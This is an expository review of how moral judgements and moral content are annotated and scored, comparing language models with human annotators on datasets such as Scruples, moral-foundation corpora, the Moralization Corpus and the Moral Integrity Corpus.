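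The scores below are macro F1, the unweighted average of the F1 scores for each label. "Guessing" means picking labels at random in proportion to how common they are.

| Test set | Guessing | Best model in 2021 | Person | Estimated ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anecdotes (five labels) | 0.191 | 0.305 | 0.490 | 0.707 |
| Pairs of actions (two labels) | 0.505 | 0.783 | 0.804 | 0.846 |

The best models were versions of RoBERTa trained on the task. The researchers concluded that models could learn simple ethical judgements and that much of the difficulty of the anecdotes came from following complicated stories. Scores are usually lower on a five-way choice than on a two-way choice, so the raw scores exaggerate the contrast. But a fairer comparison still supports the conclusion. The best model covered 82% of the distance from guessing to the ceiling on the pairs, and only 22% on the anecdotes.

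A person covered 58% of that distance on the anecdotes. A model with an F1 of 0.6 would therefore have scored well above human performance but well below the ceiling, which is why Lourie and colleagues call human performance a misleadingly low target for ambiguous tasks.

The oracle's score of 0.707 is a macro F1, which gives every label equal weight, not the share of anecdotes it gets right. "More information", with about 2% of the votes, counts for as much as "the other party was wrong", with more than half. A predictor could in principle outscore the oracle, which always picks the most likely label. That strategy is the best one for accuracy but, as the researchers acknowledge, not for every metric. If a rare label has a 40% chance of being right and a common one has 45%, choosing the rare label can raise macro F1.

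The model scores are now mainly of historical interest, because RoBERTa is tiny by current standards. In *AltRA-Test*, Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026) ran much newer models on 300 of the anecdotes. They repeatedly drew three human votes per anecdote, replaced one with the model's answer, and calculated Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement, before and after the replacement. All-human panels had an alpha of 0.38. Replacing one person with Gemini 3.1 Pro raised it to 0.45, while the panels with GPT-5.6 Terra had an alpha of 0.39, those with GPT-5.6 Luna 0.35, and those with the small open model Llama-3.2-3B 0.08.

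These figures measure agreement and can't be compared with an F1 of 0.707, but they allow a rough comparison between the models and people. A panel of three contains three pairs, and replacing one member changes two of them. If Gemini 3.1 Pro uses each label about as often as people do, its agreement *x* with a single person satisfies (0.38 + 2*x*)/3 = 0.45, so *x* is about 0.49, compared with 0.38 between two people. The model therefore seems to predict a forum user's vote better than another user's vote does, just as the oracle would. Some of its lead could come from memorization, if it trained on the anecdotes and their votes.

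### What a ceiling applies to

A ceiling applies only to the population, question and metric it was calculated for. If 95% of a forum's users choose an answer but only 60% of the wider public would, the ceiling for predicting a random person's answer is 0.95 on the forum and 0.60 among the wider public. A narrow pool of crowdworkers can produce a misleadingly high ceiling in the same way. The wording of the question also matters, because people might be divided on whether the woman wronged her friend but nearly unanimous that she should apologise.

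A ceiling of this kind doesn't limit how often a model can be morally right. Suppose that 90% of annotators say it is fine to hit a child for lying, and that they are wrong. On that question, the oracle matches a random annotator 90% of the time, while a model that gives the correct answer matches only 10% of the time. So we can't tell from a low score alone whether a model is poor at predicting annotators' answers or disagrees with annotators who are mistaken.

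### Knowing who is judging

The oracle is given the share of people who would choose each answer, but not which annotator's answer it has to match. Suppose the annotators come from two equally large groups, and everyone in one group says an act is wrong while everyone in the other says it is fine. The pooled labels split 50–50, so the ceiling against a random annotator is 0.5. If the oracle is also given the annotator's group, the ceiling rises to 1.0.

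Real groups are rarely so uniform. If 80% of one group and 40% of the other call an act wrong, the pooled ceiling is 0.60. With group information, the best guess is "wrong" for the first group and "fine" for the second, which matches 80% and 60% of annotators and raises the ceiling to 0.70. But if the shares are 90% and 60%, the ceiling is 0.75 with or without the information, because "wrong" is the better guess for both groups. Information about annotators raises the ceiling only if it sometimes changes the best guess. That may be one reason why Wan and colleagues got mixed results when they used age, ethnicity and gender to predict disagreement.

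Some researchers go further and train perspectivist models, which predict how a particular annotator would label an item. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of this work, reports that evaluation has expanded to include separate scores for each annotator. For example, the annotator-level F1 in *Hypernetworks for Perspectivist Adaptation* (2025) is the unweighted average of each annotator's F1 score, so someone who labelled 20 items counts as much as someone who labelled 2,000.

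A higher maximum score helps only if models can get closer to it, and they predict dissenting annotators worst. *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?* (2026) reports that prediction error was larger for annotators who disagreed more with the others in their dataset. On a 100-point scale, each standard deviation of extra disagreement added more than 200 to the mean squared error. Having little training data for an annotator had no statistically significant effect, although the researchers had expected it to make predictions worse. Collecting more labels from dissenters may therefore not be enough to make models predict them well.

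### Separating opinions from slips

Even a predictor given each judge's identity can't predict their slips. In *The Disagreement Deconvolution*, Gordon, Zhou and colleagues (2021) try to remove slips from the score while keeping real disagreement. They define a person's primary label as the one that person would give most often if they labelled the same item repeatedly. They estimate how often recorded labels differ from primary labels using datasets in which annotators answered some questions more than once. For datasets without repeats, they approximate the rate from patterns in the table of who gave which label to which item.

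A simplified case with two labels shows why repeated questions help. Suppose each answer has a 10% chance of being a slip. The same person's two answers to a repeated question then match with probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82, so researchers who observe 82% consistency can infer the 10% slip rate. If 74% of the recorded votes on an act are for "wrong", the share *s* of people who really hold that view satisfies 0.9*s* + 0.1(1 − *s*) = 0.74, which gives *s* = 0.80. The best possible accuracy is therefore 74% for predicting a recorded vote and 80% for predicting a person's settled opinion.

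Gordon and colleagues compare each of a model's decisions with every annotator's primary label instead of one majority label. They argue that this suits systems that must make a single decision, such as whether to remove a comment, because some users will object whatever the system does. On a well-known task of detecting toxic comments, reported scores had reached 0.95 on ROC AUC, a measure on which 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Scored this way, even an oracle that predicted every aggregated label correctly would reach only 0.73. The change made little difference for object recognition in images, where people rarely disagree. Toxicity is related to moral wrongness but not the same thing, so 0.73 is not the limit for moral verdicts, but scores on moral datasets with comparable disagreement should also fall a lot.

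### Tests for replacing annotators with a model

A researcher with 100,000 posts to label may only need a model that labels them at least as well as another annotator would, even if it falls well short of the ceiling. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose a statistical test of whether a model meets that standard. The test needs at least three annotators and usually 50 to 100 items.

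The researcher sets one annotator aside and counts, for each item, how many of the remaining annotators agree with the model and how many agree with the excluded annotator. Let *F* be the share of items on which the model's count is at least as high as the excluded annotator's, and *H* the share on which the excluded annotator's count is at least as high as the model's, so ties count towards both. The model counts as beating that annotator if *F* is significantly greater than *H* − *ε*, where *ε* is an allowance for the model being cheaper. The researcher repeats this for every annotator, corrects for the number of comparisons, and accepts the model if it beats at least half of them.

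Calderon and colleagues tested six models, including GPT-4o, on ten datasets. On nine of them, at least one model passed with some form of prompt. The dataset closest to moral detection asks yes-or-no questions about how articles frame climate change, including some about moral framing. GPT-4o beat all four trained annotators on this dataset, even though it matched the majority label only 80% of the time.

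Whether a model passes depends heavily on *ε*. The recommended values are 0.1 for crowdworkers, 0.15 for trained annotators and 0.2 for experts. When the researchers varied *ε* for four of their models, nearly all of them failed on every dataset when *ε* was below 0.05 and passed on almost every dataset when it was above 0.3. A report that a model "can replace annotators" is therefore hard to interpret unless it also gives *ε*.

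The test also rewards conformity. Calderon and colleagues prove that a predictor that always gives the majority vote does at least as well as the absent annotator on every item. If the annotator voted with the majority, the two tie; otherwise, the majority answer has more support among the remaining annotators. This predictor is stronger than the oracle because it uses the actual votes. It would get a perfect result on a set of moral questions without expressing a minority view. For subjective tasks, the researchers suggest giving more weight to minority votes or to annotators from particular groups.

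The original test can't be run on Scruples, because the dataset doesn't identify who cast each vote. Omar and colleagues designed their test for such datasets. A model passes if, in at least 95% of random resamples, replacing one human vote per item with the model's lowers the panel's agreement by less than a set margin. With panels of three, the default margin is 10% of the human disagreement, measured as 1 minus alpha. Human disagreement on Scruples is 0.62, so alpha may fall by about 0.06, from 0.38 to about 0.32. Across 20 datasets of many kinds, models passed in 71 of 201 model-dataset combinations, and in 95 when each model used its best prompt.

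The test is easy to pass when annotators barely agree. On an evenly split yes-or-no question, a coin toss predicts the other annotators as well as any annotator does. In simulations by Omar and colleagues, a model that answered at random never passed when the human alpha was above 0.1, but it passed in 62% to 92% of runs when alpha was below 0.05. They recommend using the test only if alpha is at least 0.2. They also point out that the test can't detect errors the model shares with the annotators. On moral questions, these could include a shared prejudice.

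A model can pass on the whole pool of annotators and still fit a smaller group poorly. In another simulation with a larger and a smaller group of annotators, models that followed the larger group usually passed, while those that followed the smaller group rarely passed when the larger one dominated. Omar and colleagues therefore offer a version that tests each group separately, and another that fails a model if it makes the panel agree too much.

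They ran the group version of the test on DICES-350, a set of 350 chatbot conversations that 123 people had rated for safety. Four models passed on the whole pool, but only Gemma-3-12B passed in all 13 groups defined by age, education, gender and race. The other three all failed among the 22 Latinx annotators, and one also failed in two other groups. The failures were narrow, and with 13 tests per model, a few could easily be due to chance.

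## Scoring a model that detects moral content in text

To score a model that detects moral foundations, researchers compare its answers with one reference label for each text. Annotators often disagree about a text, so researchers must choose a rule for combining their votes. That choice can determine whether a study finds that models detect too little moral content or too much.

### Three rules for split votes

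The majority rule marks a foundation as present if most annotators say "yes". Ties must be settled separately. *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (2026), which compares ethical judgements by people and models, excludes items without a usable majority. It treats the majority label as a practical point of comparison, not as moral truth. The inclusive rule marks a foundation as present if at least one annotator says "yes".

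Skorski and Landowska used a Dawid-Skene model, which estimates each annotator's rates of misses and false alarms and weights their votes accordingly. The model also estimates how common the foundation is, and it assumes that annotators make their errors independently. The probability that a text carries the foundation is then proportional to the foundation's overall frequency, multiplied by each annotator's probability of voting as they did on a text that carries it. A computer adjusts all the estimates together until they fit the votes as well as possible.

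Suppose that 20% of texts carry a foundation, and that each of three annotators catches half of those and wrongly flags 7% of the rest. One annotator says "yes" to a text and two say "no". This split has probability 3 × 0.5 × 0.5² = 0.375 if the text carries the foundation, and 3 × 0.07 × 0.93² ≈ 0.182 if it doesn't. The probability that the text carries it is therefore

(0.2 × 0.375) / (0.2 × 0.375 + 0.8 × 0.182) ≈ 0.34.

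| "Yes" votes out of three | Share of all texts | Probability that the text carries the foundation | Majority rule | Inclusive rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 67% | 0.04 | no | no |
| 1 | 22% | 0.34 | no | yes |
| 2 | 9% | 0.87 | yes | yes |
| 3 | 3% | 0.99 | yes | yes |

The majority rule finds half of the texts that carry the foundation. The inclusive rule finds seven eighths of them, but 47% of the texts the inclusive rule marks don't carry it.

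A perfect detector would flag exactly the right 20% of texts. Yet half of its flags would count as mistakes when scored against the majority labels, so it would appear to over-detect moral content. It would also appear to miss 47% of cases if the inclusive labels were used instead.

If all annotators had the same error rates, a Dawid-Skene model and the majority rule would identify the same texts as probably carrying the foundation. They can differ when some annotators are more careful than others. When only one annotator says "yes", the probability that the text carries the foundation rises from 0.34 to 0.78 if that annotator wrongly flags only 1% of texts, and falls to 0.15 if they wrongly flag 20%.

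### Three models as extra annotators

Skorski and Landowska used their Dawid-Skene model to score Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 4 Maverick on the Twitter, Reddit and news corpora, which hold over 100,000 texts with more than 250,000 human annotations. They told each language model that it was an expert in moral psychology and asked it to answer true or false to whether the text expressed each foundation. They avoided instructions that might make a model flag foundations more or less often. Asking for step-by-step reasoning made no significant difference.

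The researchers added each language model separately as another annotator, so the method estimated its error rates the same way as people's. Their main measure is balanced accuracy, which averages the share of texts with a moral foundation that an annotator identifies and the share of texts without it that the annotator correctly leaves unlabelled. Guessing scores 50%. The table averages their results over the three corpora and the three language models.

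| Foundation | Balanced accuracy: models | People | Missed cases: models | People | False alarms: models | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Care | 85% | 70% | 10% | 51% | 20% | 9% |
| Fairness | 80% | 71% | 22% | 46% | 18% | 11% |
| Loyalty | 82% | 68% | 18% | 53% | 19% | 10% |
| Authority | 81% | 67% | 20% | 55% | 18% | 12% |
| Sanctity | 84% | 67% | 25% | 59% | 7% | 8% |

Skorski and Landowska report that, overall, the models missed the foundation in 19.4% of the texts that contained it, while people missed it in 52.7%. The models' advantage comes entirely from missing fewer cases, because they raised more false alarms than people did (16.1% of texts without the foundation, compared with 10.1%).

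The researchers' main claim is that the models typically rank among the top 25% of human annotators. This is a fair summary for single foundations, because the model reached at least the 75th percentile in 38 of the 45 combinations of model, corpus and foundation. Landowska's university, Kozminski University, published an article whose title, *Does AI have a “better conscience” than we do?*, suggests much more than this. The study measured whether a model can recognise an appeal to loyalty, which requires no view about when people ought to be loyal.

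The models did much worse at deciding whether a text had any moral content. On Reddit, DeepSeek and Llama ranked at the 14th percentile, meaning each came last when ranked with the six human annotators. Claude ranked in the middle, and all three models scored below the human average of 75%. On Twitter, they ranked between the 42nd and 54th percentiles.

A model can do well on every foundation but badly at detecting whether a text has any moral content, probably because a single false alarm is enough to make a text count as moral. If false alarms for the five foundations were independent, Llama would wrongly flag at least one foundation in about 66% of Reddit texts that had none, compared with 26% for the average annotator. In practice, false alarms tend to fall on the same texts, so both figures are too high, but the gap would still lower Llama's score.

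Some error rates are also much higher than the average. Claude wrongly flagged care in 35.8% of the tweets that didn't appeal to it, while the average student annotator did so in 6.9%. If 20% of tweets appealed to care, about 61% of Claude's flags would be false alarms, compared with 36% of the student's. But Claude would miss only 7.2% of the tweets that did appeal to care, while the student would miss 50.3%. Claude may therefore suit someone who plans to check every flagged tweet by hand, but a researcher who only counts flags would greatly overestimate how often people appeal to care.

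The scores are also partly circular, because each model's own answers help determine the estimated truth. In the worked case, a text with one "yes" from three people has a 0.34 probability that its true label is "yes". Adding a language model with the study's average error rates changes that probability to 0.72 if the model answers "yes" and 0.11 if it answers "no". People's votes help their own scores in the same way, but a language model votes on every text.

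This matters most in the news corpus, which has only about 1.3 human votes per text, so each model supplied over 40% of the votes. The models also ranked highest there, with all 15 results for single foundations at or above the 75th percentile. But extra votes don't guarantee a good rank. GPT-5 mini, a weaker model with results reported only for the news corpus, fell below the median person on three of the five foundations.

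### The same texts under simpler rules

Earlier studies tested models on these corpora with simpler rules, and their results tend to go in the directions the worked case predicts. *Large Language Models meet moral values* (Bulla, De Giorgis and colleagues, 2025) applied the majority rule to Reddit comments. Averaged over the foundations, GPT-4 caught 70% of the majority labels, but only 48% of its flags matched one, and for authority only 19% did. Even the perfect detector in the worked case would have only 50% of its flags confirmed by the majority labels, so low match rates alone do not show that GPT-4 badly over-detects moral content.

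Bulla and colleagues also compared GPT-4 with people on comments about everyday life. They left out each annotator in turn, formed a majority label from the others, and scored both the annotator and GPT-4 against it. GPT-4's weighted F1 was 0.66, compared with 0.59 for people. The researchers suggest that GPT-4 predicts the average judgement better than a single person does, an advantage shared by any good predictor of a majority. When they used only the best annotator for each moral foundation, people scored slightly higher than GPT-4, at 0.71 to 0.69.

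Their comments were also easier than the full corpus. They excluded comments about French politics because annotators agreed too little, as well as comments with only one annotator and comments given both "non-moral" and moral labels. About a third of the corpus remained. *Noise Audits Improve Moral Foundation Classification* (2022) reports that similar filtering, removing the noisiest annotations from the training data, made models better at the task. But a score on filtered texts can't show how a model handles texts that people disagree about.

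The inclusive rule led Skórski and Landowska to the opposite criticism in their earlier paper, *The Moral Gap of Large Language Models* (2025), which concluded that language models systematically under-detect moral content. Both papers tested Claude Sonnet 4 on text from Twitter and Reddit, so their results can be compared directly.

| Claude Sonnet 4 | Missed cases: inclusive rule | Missed cases: Dawid-Skene | False alarms: inclusive rule | False alarms: Dawid-Skene |
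|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sanctity, Reddit | 69.5% | 7.9% | 6.4% | 9.5% |
| Sanctity, Twitter | 64.6% | 7.8% | 9.5% | 12.2% |
| Care, Reddit | 31.6% | 5.3% | 19.2% | 15.2% |
| Care, Twitter | 25.4% | 7.2% | 33.9% | 35.8% |

The difference is more likely to come from the reference labels than from the prompts, which also differed between the two papers. The inclusive rule counts many texts with a single "yes" vote as cases of sanctity, while the Dawid-Skene model treats most of them as probable mistakes. The prompts may still explain part of the difference, but a prompt that made Claude flag far more texts should also have raised its false alarms a lot, and these hardly changed.

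The earlier paper also shows that changing the prompt can reduce one kind of error while increasing the other. With a prompt designed to catch more, Claude's missed cases for "any moral content" on Reddit fell from 17.8% to 6.7%, but its false alarms rose from 36.9% to 62.6%, and its F1 score barely changed. A claim that a model over-detects or under-detects therefore applies only to the model, prompt and reference label tested, and a different prompt might reverse it.

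### Do people miss moral content, or do models read it in?

Skorski and Landowska argue that people systematically miss real moral content. But they base their figure of 52.7% on the assumption that each text has one true answer, so they may have counted some reasonable readings as errors. According to Falk and Lapesa, language technology researchers now largely accept that disagreement is part of what makes a task subjective.

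The researchers also asked an independent expert to review selected posts in which a model had found much more moral content than human annotators had. The expert agreed with the model in most cases. This is evidence that people miss some moral content, but it doesn't show how often, because the researchers chose posts where the model and the annotators differed sharply.

In the worked case, roughly five in six of the model's extra finds would be false alarms. Out of 1,000 texts, about 668 would get no "yes" votes, and only 25 of those would carry the foundation. A language model with the study's average error rates would flag about 20 of the 25, but also about 104 of the other 643. The expert's result was much more favourable, possibly because people tend to miss the same subtle texts, contrary to the assumption of independent errors. The selected posts may also have been unusually clear,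 or the expert may have interpreted texts as generously as the model did.

Skorski and Landowska print three Reddit comments in which no annotator had found moral language, and they support both sides of the dispute:

- One commenter condemns a therapist for telling a patient's wife something in confidence, and calls this immoral and extremely disrespectful. It is hard to deny that the comment is moral. But Claude flagged all five foundations, including sanctity, on the grounds that the comment treats confidentiality as sacred. The commenter doesn't say that.
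- Another scolds someone for waiting a week without reporting a stolen cat. Claude flagged care and fairness, which is reasonable, and also authority, because the commenter mentions the police. Telling someone to report a theft is practical advice and need not express respect for authority.
- A third asks whether Macron should dispose of the Algerian dictator, and complains that France did little for the uprisings of 2010–2012. Claude inferred a concern for people harmed under the dictator. The writer may well have had that concern, but the comment doesn't mention any harm.

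An annotator may have noticed the moral content of the first comment and chosen the Reddit corpus's "thin morality" label, which doesn't record a foundation. The bare word "immoral" plausibly fits that label.

People and models also followed different instructions. Hoover and colleagues expected the Twitter annotators to use weak moral signals but avoid unfounded speculation about what a writer meant. The prompt for the language models did not warn against this speculation. An annotator who could find an appeal to care only by speculating was right to leave it out, so some of the "missed" cases may not be mistakes. A fairer test would give people and models the same guide and ask experts to label a random sample of texts without knowing whether people or models had flagged them.

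### Experts, students and models on moralizing language

Becker, Sommer and colleagues came closer to such a test in *The Moralization Corpus* (2025). They studied the narrower target of moralization, which means invoking a moral value to support a demand. "We should all stop eating meat because it causes unnecessary suffering to animals" is a moralization, but a neutral report that researchers collected data on child poverty is not. The demand can be implicit, as when someone complains that women still earn less than men despite a constitutional guarantee of equality.

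The researchers collected 11,503 German passages from sources such as parliamentary debates, letters to newspapers and Wikipedia discussions. Two annotators with a background in linguistics decided whether each passage was a moralization, agreeing with a kappa of 0.71, and an expert settled their disagreements. Three experts later reread the test set passages labelled as non-moralizing and found 278 more moralizations, over a third of the total in the final test set. Even trained people can therefore miss many moralizations on a first reading.

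But rereading only the passages labelled "no" can only raise the number of moralizations. Becker and colleagues also had three experts and two student assistants label 150 of the test passages afresh, using the same detailed instructions as the language models. In the corpus, 49% of these passages are labelled as moralizations. The experts gave that label to 38% on average, the students to 23–24%, and the models to 59% on average.

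The students may have missed cases that the experts caught. Becker and colleagues think that people who know the project flag more because its definition of moralization is broader than the everyday one. The models flagged even more than the experts, but that doesn't mean they were better still. The experts agreed with each other more than the students or the models did among themselves. Having worked on the project together would make the experts' answers more alike, but they had at least learned to apply the definition consistently. The models' labels were also closer to the students' than to the experts'. If the models were simply better at what the experts were doing, we would expect them to agree with the experts more than the students did.

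The researchers then examined passages that the models had flagged as moralizing but most of the five people had not. Some used words such as "duty" or "responsibility" in a neutral description or a quotation, some lacked context that a reader would need, and some were borderline, with either answer defensible. The better models made more of the borderline mistakes, while the weaker ones more often flagged neutral passages. The models also missed moralizations, usually because they overlooked a demand, especially an implicit one.

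The prompt's definition of moral content had a large effect on scores. The five models scored between 0.36 and 0.63 on macro F1 with minimal instructions, and between 0.68 and 0.78 with each model's best prompt, which set out the criteria in detail. Adding worked examples or asking for an explanation didn't consistently help. Some apparent failures to detect moral content therefore happen because the prompt doesn't explain what counts as moral content.

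Comparing a model with individual people, as Becker and colleagues did for agreement, avoids the need for a rule on split votes. *EMONA* (2024) made this comparison for events described in 25 news articles. GPT-4 agreed with the annotators less than they agreed with one another, and the gap was widest when the task was to choose among ten kinds of virtue and vice. GPT-4 is now several generations old, so the result is weak evidence about current models.

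### Specialised detectors and newer models

Researchers can also train a small model on a corpus instead of prompting a large general one. In *Less Is Moral*, Fu and Rizoiu (2026) built a detector called CHARM on Llama-3.1-8B. They trained it on 30% of the training data from the Twitter, Reddit and news corpora, plus a smaller set of tweets in which people had marked the words that supported each label. They report AUC, the chance that a detector scores a text with a given moral foundation higher than one without it. AUC measures ranking, so a threshold set too low or too high doesn't reduce it.

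| Test set | CHARM (trained) | MoVa (prompted) |
|---|---|---|
| Twitter corpus | 0.87 | 0.77 |
| Reddit corpus | 0.91 | 0.80 |
| News corpus | 0.83 | 0.68 |
| Debate arguments | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Rules of thumb about everyday life | 0.77 | 0.76 |
| Rules of thumb about chatbot replies | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| Psychologists' scenarios | 0.89 | 0.96 |

MoVa prompts a general language model without training it on these corpora. CHARM leads MoVa by 0.10 to 0.15 on the first three test sets, but the lead disappears or reverses on the last four, which come from corpora CHARM was not trained on. CHARM probably learned, in part, how the annotators of the first three corpora used their labels. This helps when extending a corpus to more texts of the same kind, but CHARM would also miss any moral content that the annotators habitually overlooked.

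These comparisons don't show how well the best current models would do. Claude Sonnet 4 dates from May 2025, and Qwen2.5-32B, the other prompted model that Fu and Rizoiu tested, is older. *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (2026) covers GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Part of its analysis uses a dictionary that scores 3,270 words by moral foundation, with scores that come from the crowdworkers who highlighted the news corpus. Newer models may well make fewer mistakes, but they can't fix the reference labels. In the worked case, the perfect detector still appears to miss 47% of cases under the inclusive rule.

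MoVa's best result, an AUC of 0.96, was on the psychologists' scenarios. The psychologists wrote each one to violate a particular foundation, so there is much less doubt about the correct label. The result suggests that prompted models can recognise the foundations well when a text expresses one clearly, although the set has only 132 scenarios and models may have seen them in training. Ordinary tweets and comments are harder partly because the people who wrote them weren't trying to illustrate a foundation, and readers can reasonably disagree about whether a text expresses one.

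## Identifying the moral stance in a chatbot's reply

A detector can correctly find that a reply concerns loyalty without identifying the reply's moral stance, meaning whether it defends or condemns a disloyal act. A reply may only imply its stance. For example, the woman who lied about the birthday dinner might ask a chatbot how to make her friend stop overreacting. If the chatbot offers three tips for calming the friend down and doesn't mention the lie, it implies that the friend's anger is the problem.

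### Why a reply is harder to read than a story

A chatbot's reply may make sense only together with the question before it, whereas a story usually contains the act that annotators have to judge. *The Moral Integrity Corpus* (Ziems, Yu and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a chatbot that was asked about its latest romantic interest and said it had discovered how much it loved its sister. Without the question, nothing would be wrong with that reply. Another chatbot supported its country's troops but not the war in Iraq, so a single label of "for" or "against" would misdescribe its reply. Some questions, such as which member of your family you would kill if you had to, have no acceptable direct answer.

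In *MoralDial*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2022) trained RoBERTa to classify whether a chatbot's answer agreed with a moral rule, disagreed with it, or did neither. The model's F1 score was 0.738 when it was given the user's question along with the answer, and 0.667 without the question. Evidently, many answers reveal a stance by themselves, but others can't be interpreted properly without the question.

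A reply can also take a moral stance by leaving an assumption unchallenged. *ELEPHANT* (2025), a test for flattery in chatbots' advice, calls this "accepting framing". In its example, someone who was almost hit by a car asks how to become more fearless. A reply that only gives tips accepts that the fear is a fault. It could instead challenge the framing by pointing out that such fear is reasonable and protective.

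Many premises deserve no challenge. *FIGS* (2026) applied ELEPHANT's scoring to replies from GPT-5.6 Luna. The framing score distinguished two equally warm replies that reached opposite conclusions, but when the style of delivery varied, it was also high for correct replies. A high score therefore shows that the reply accepted the question's framing, but someone still has to judge whether that framing was fair.

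Hedging also makes a reply's stance hard to identify. Of the four models that Ayad and Mitra tested on everyday conflicts, Gemini 2.5 Flash gave explicit verdicts most often, but it also made the heaviest overall use of words that signal uncertainty or certainty. A reply can contain many tentative words and still blame someone, so counting them is a poor way to find replies without a stance. (Ayad and Mitra counted replies with more than five such words, which also favours long replies.) People also found it hard to judge whether a reply contained an explicit verdict. Two annotators agreed with a kappa of only 0.45, and the researchers settled disagreements in favour of "explicit verdict".

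### Describing a stance with rules of thumb

Ziems and colleagues describe a reply's stance through rules of thumb, one-sentence moral rules that the reply follows or breaks. For each question and chatbot reply, three annotators independently wrote one rule each. The rule had to contain a judgement and an action, and make sense to someone who hadn't seen the exchange. For a chatbot that said it would laugh if a villain forced it to kill a parent, "It is wrong to laugh at your parents' death" was acceptable, but "It is wrong to be insensitive" was too vague.

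Each annotator then answered four questions about their own rule:

- Does the reply agree with the rule, disagree with it, or neither?
- What share of people worldwide would agree with the rule?
- How severe is it to break the rule, from 1 (fine) to 5 (worst)?
- Which of the six moral foundations, if any, does the rule involve?

They also rewrote the reply so that it followed their rule or was neutral. The corpus contains about 38,000 prompt-reply pairs, 114,000 sets of answers and 99,000 distinct rules.

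In the paper's main example, someone asks a chatbot whether it ever smokes marijuana illegally. The chatbot replies that it smokes to relax and that marijuana helps with anxiety. The example has four rules instead of the usual three.

| Rule of thumb | The reply | Foundations |
|---|---|---|
| Using harmful substances is bad | breaks it | care |
| Trying recreational drugs is okay | follows it | liberty |
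| Breaking the law is wrong | breaks it | authority |
| People should be free to use any medical treatment that works | follows it | care, liberty |

The rule about the law applies only because the question contains the word "illegally". The reply doesn't name the drug, so a reader who saw only the reply might think it was about tobacco.

The annotators wrote rules about different aspects of the reply, so two broken rules and two followed ones aren't a split vote. Someone could consistently think that trying drugs is okay and that breaking the law is wrong. There is no majority label to calculate, and another annotator might add a fifth rule, such as one about admitting to a crime. The list describes some of the views a reader could find in the reply, but it doesn't establish whether the reply was acceptable.

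The foundation labels depend partly on what the researchers taught the annotators. Annotators had to live in the United States and answer at least six of seven test questions correctly before they could start. In one question, they had to choose the foundation that best fits the rule that lying is wrong, and the correct answer was loyalty. Someone who thinks of lying mainly as unfair or harmful would have got this question wrong. If annotators later agree that a rule about the birthday lie concerns loyalty, some of that agreement comes from the test.

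### How well people and models label the rules

To check reliability, Ziems and colleagues asked new annotators to rate each rule out of context, with three people per rule. They report intraclass correlations between 0.42 and 0.72 for the four kinds of rating. An intraclass correlation estimates how much of the variation in ratings comes from real differences between the items rather than from chance or differences between raters. Krippendorff's alpha, another measure of agreement, was lower for severity and consensus. The researchers had expected this because people use five-point scales differently.

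They also trained small language models to predict the original annotators' answers. The table compares the results for the better one, ALBERT, with the paper's figures for people. ALBERT received the prompt, the reply and the rule for the agreement task, but only the rule for the others.

| Task | ALBERT | People |
|---|---|---|
| Severity of breaking the rule (correlation) | 0.59 | 0.30 |
| Share of people who would agree (correlation) | 0.44 | 0.17 |
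| Each of six moral foundations (F1) | 0.41–0.75 | 0.31–0.57 |
| Whether the reply agrees with the rule (F1) | 0.760 | 0.829 |

Ziems and colleagues conclude that the models match or exceed human performance, but neither the paper nor its appendix explains how they calculated the human figures. The figures most likely come from the new annotators' ratings. If so, each person was guessing how severe another annotator had found a rule, without seeing the exchange that had prompted it. ALBERT had trained on thousands of ratings, probably including many by the same 186 annotators whose ratings it had to predict.

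The two columns may use different units. For the share of people who would agree, the average squared error is 45.2 for ALBERT and 1.18 for people, but squared errors on a five-point scale can't average more than 16.

ALBERT's severity result also seems too high given how much people disagree. Suppose each rating combines a view that everyone shares with independent personal noise, and two people's ratings correlate at 0.30. A model that knew the shared view exactly would then correlate with one person's ratings at only √0.30, or about 0.55, but ALBERT reached 0.59. It may have learned how particular annotators word the rules they consider severe, or the missing context may have lowered the human figure. Either way, the comparison is decent evidence that one person's severity rating predicts another's poorly, but very weak evidence that ALBERT judges severity better than people do, since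 a model can outscore individuals just by predicting typical answers.

People did better than ALBERT at identifying a reply's stance, meaning whether it agreed with a rule. ALBERT is tiny by current standards, so today's models may well match people at this.

Ziems and colleagues also trained models to write the rules. Three workers rated the relevance of 200 rules from each version from 1 to 5. Rules from the best model, T5, averaged 4.02, almost the same as human-written rules (4.03). But nearly 28% of T5's rules scored below 2, which Ziems and colleagues counted as irrelevant.

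Those two results are hard to reconcile. If 28% of the ratings had been 1 and all the rest 5, the average would have been 3.88. Perhaps the 28% includes every rule that at least one of the three workers found irrelevant. The paper gives no matching figure for human-written rules, so we can't tell how much worse T5 was in this respect.

Workers found rules from another model, BART, more fluent than human-written ones, but BART's rules scored between 2.30 and 2.44 for relevance, about the same as rules picked at random from the corpus (2.37).

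### From rules to a score

With enough labelled rules, researchers can train a classifier to score the stance of replies that no annotator has read. Sun and colleagues took the classifier's probability that a reply agrees with a rule and subtracted its probability that the reply disagrees, which gives a score between −1 and 1. If the classifier assigns 70% to "agrees", 20% to "neither" and 10% to "disagrees", the score is 0.6.

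Their safety score is the lowest agreement score across the rules most closely related to an answer, chosen from those that annotators had rated as most widely shared and most severe to break. One clear breach therefore outweighs any number of rules the answer follows. This makes sense for catching dangerous answers, but it would be a poor summary of the marijuana reply, because the rules that reply follows are as much a part of its stance as the rules it breaks.

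Another of their scores measures whether a chatbot revises an answer after a user objects. The chatbot fails if its answer clearly conflicts with the user's rule both before and after the user states it. A chatbot can therefore pass by giving way to a bad rule. For example, it would pass if it told the woman to apologise and then dropped the advice because she said friends should overlook small lies.

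### Replies selected for moral content

The Moral Integrity Corpus can't show how often chatbots take moral stances, because Ziems and colleagues selected replies that were likely to contain them. They began with nearly 5 million questions from r/AskReddit, a forum for open-ended questions, and kept 217,700 for which both the question and the top human answer contained moral and strongly subjective words. Three chatbots answered each question, producing 653,100 question-and-reply pairs. Further filters for moral vocabulary, moral content and clarity left about 93,500 pairs, and annotators labelled a random subset.

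The filters kept about 14% of the pairs, but this isn't the share of replies with moral content, because the questions already favoured moral topics and the filters also removed vague or off-topic replies. The final filter was also a fairly inaccurate classifier, with F1 scores of 0.56 to 0.63 for moral content.

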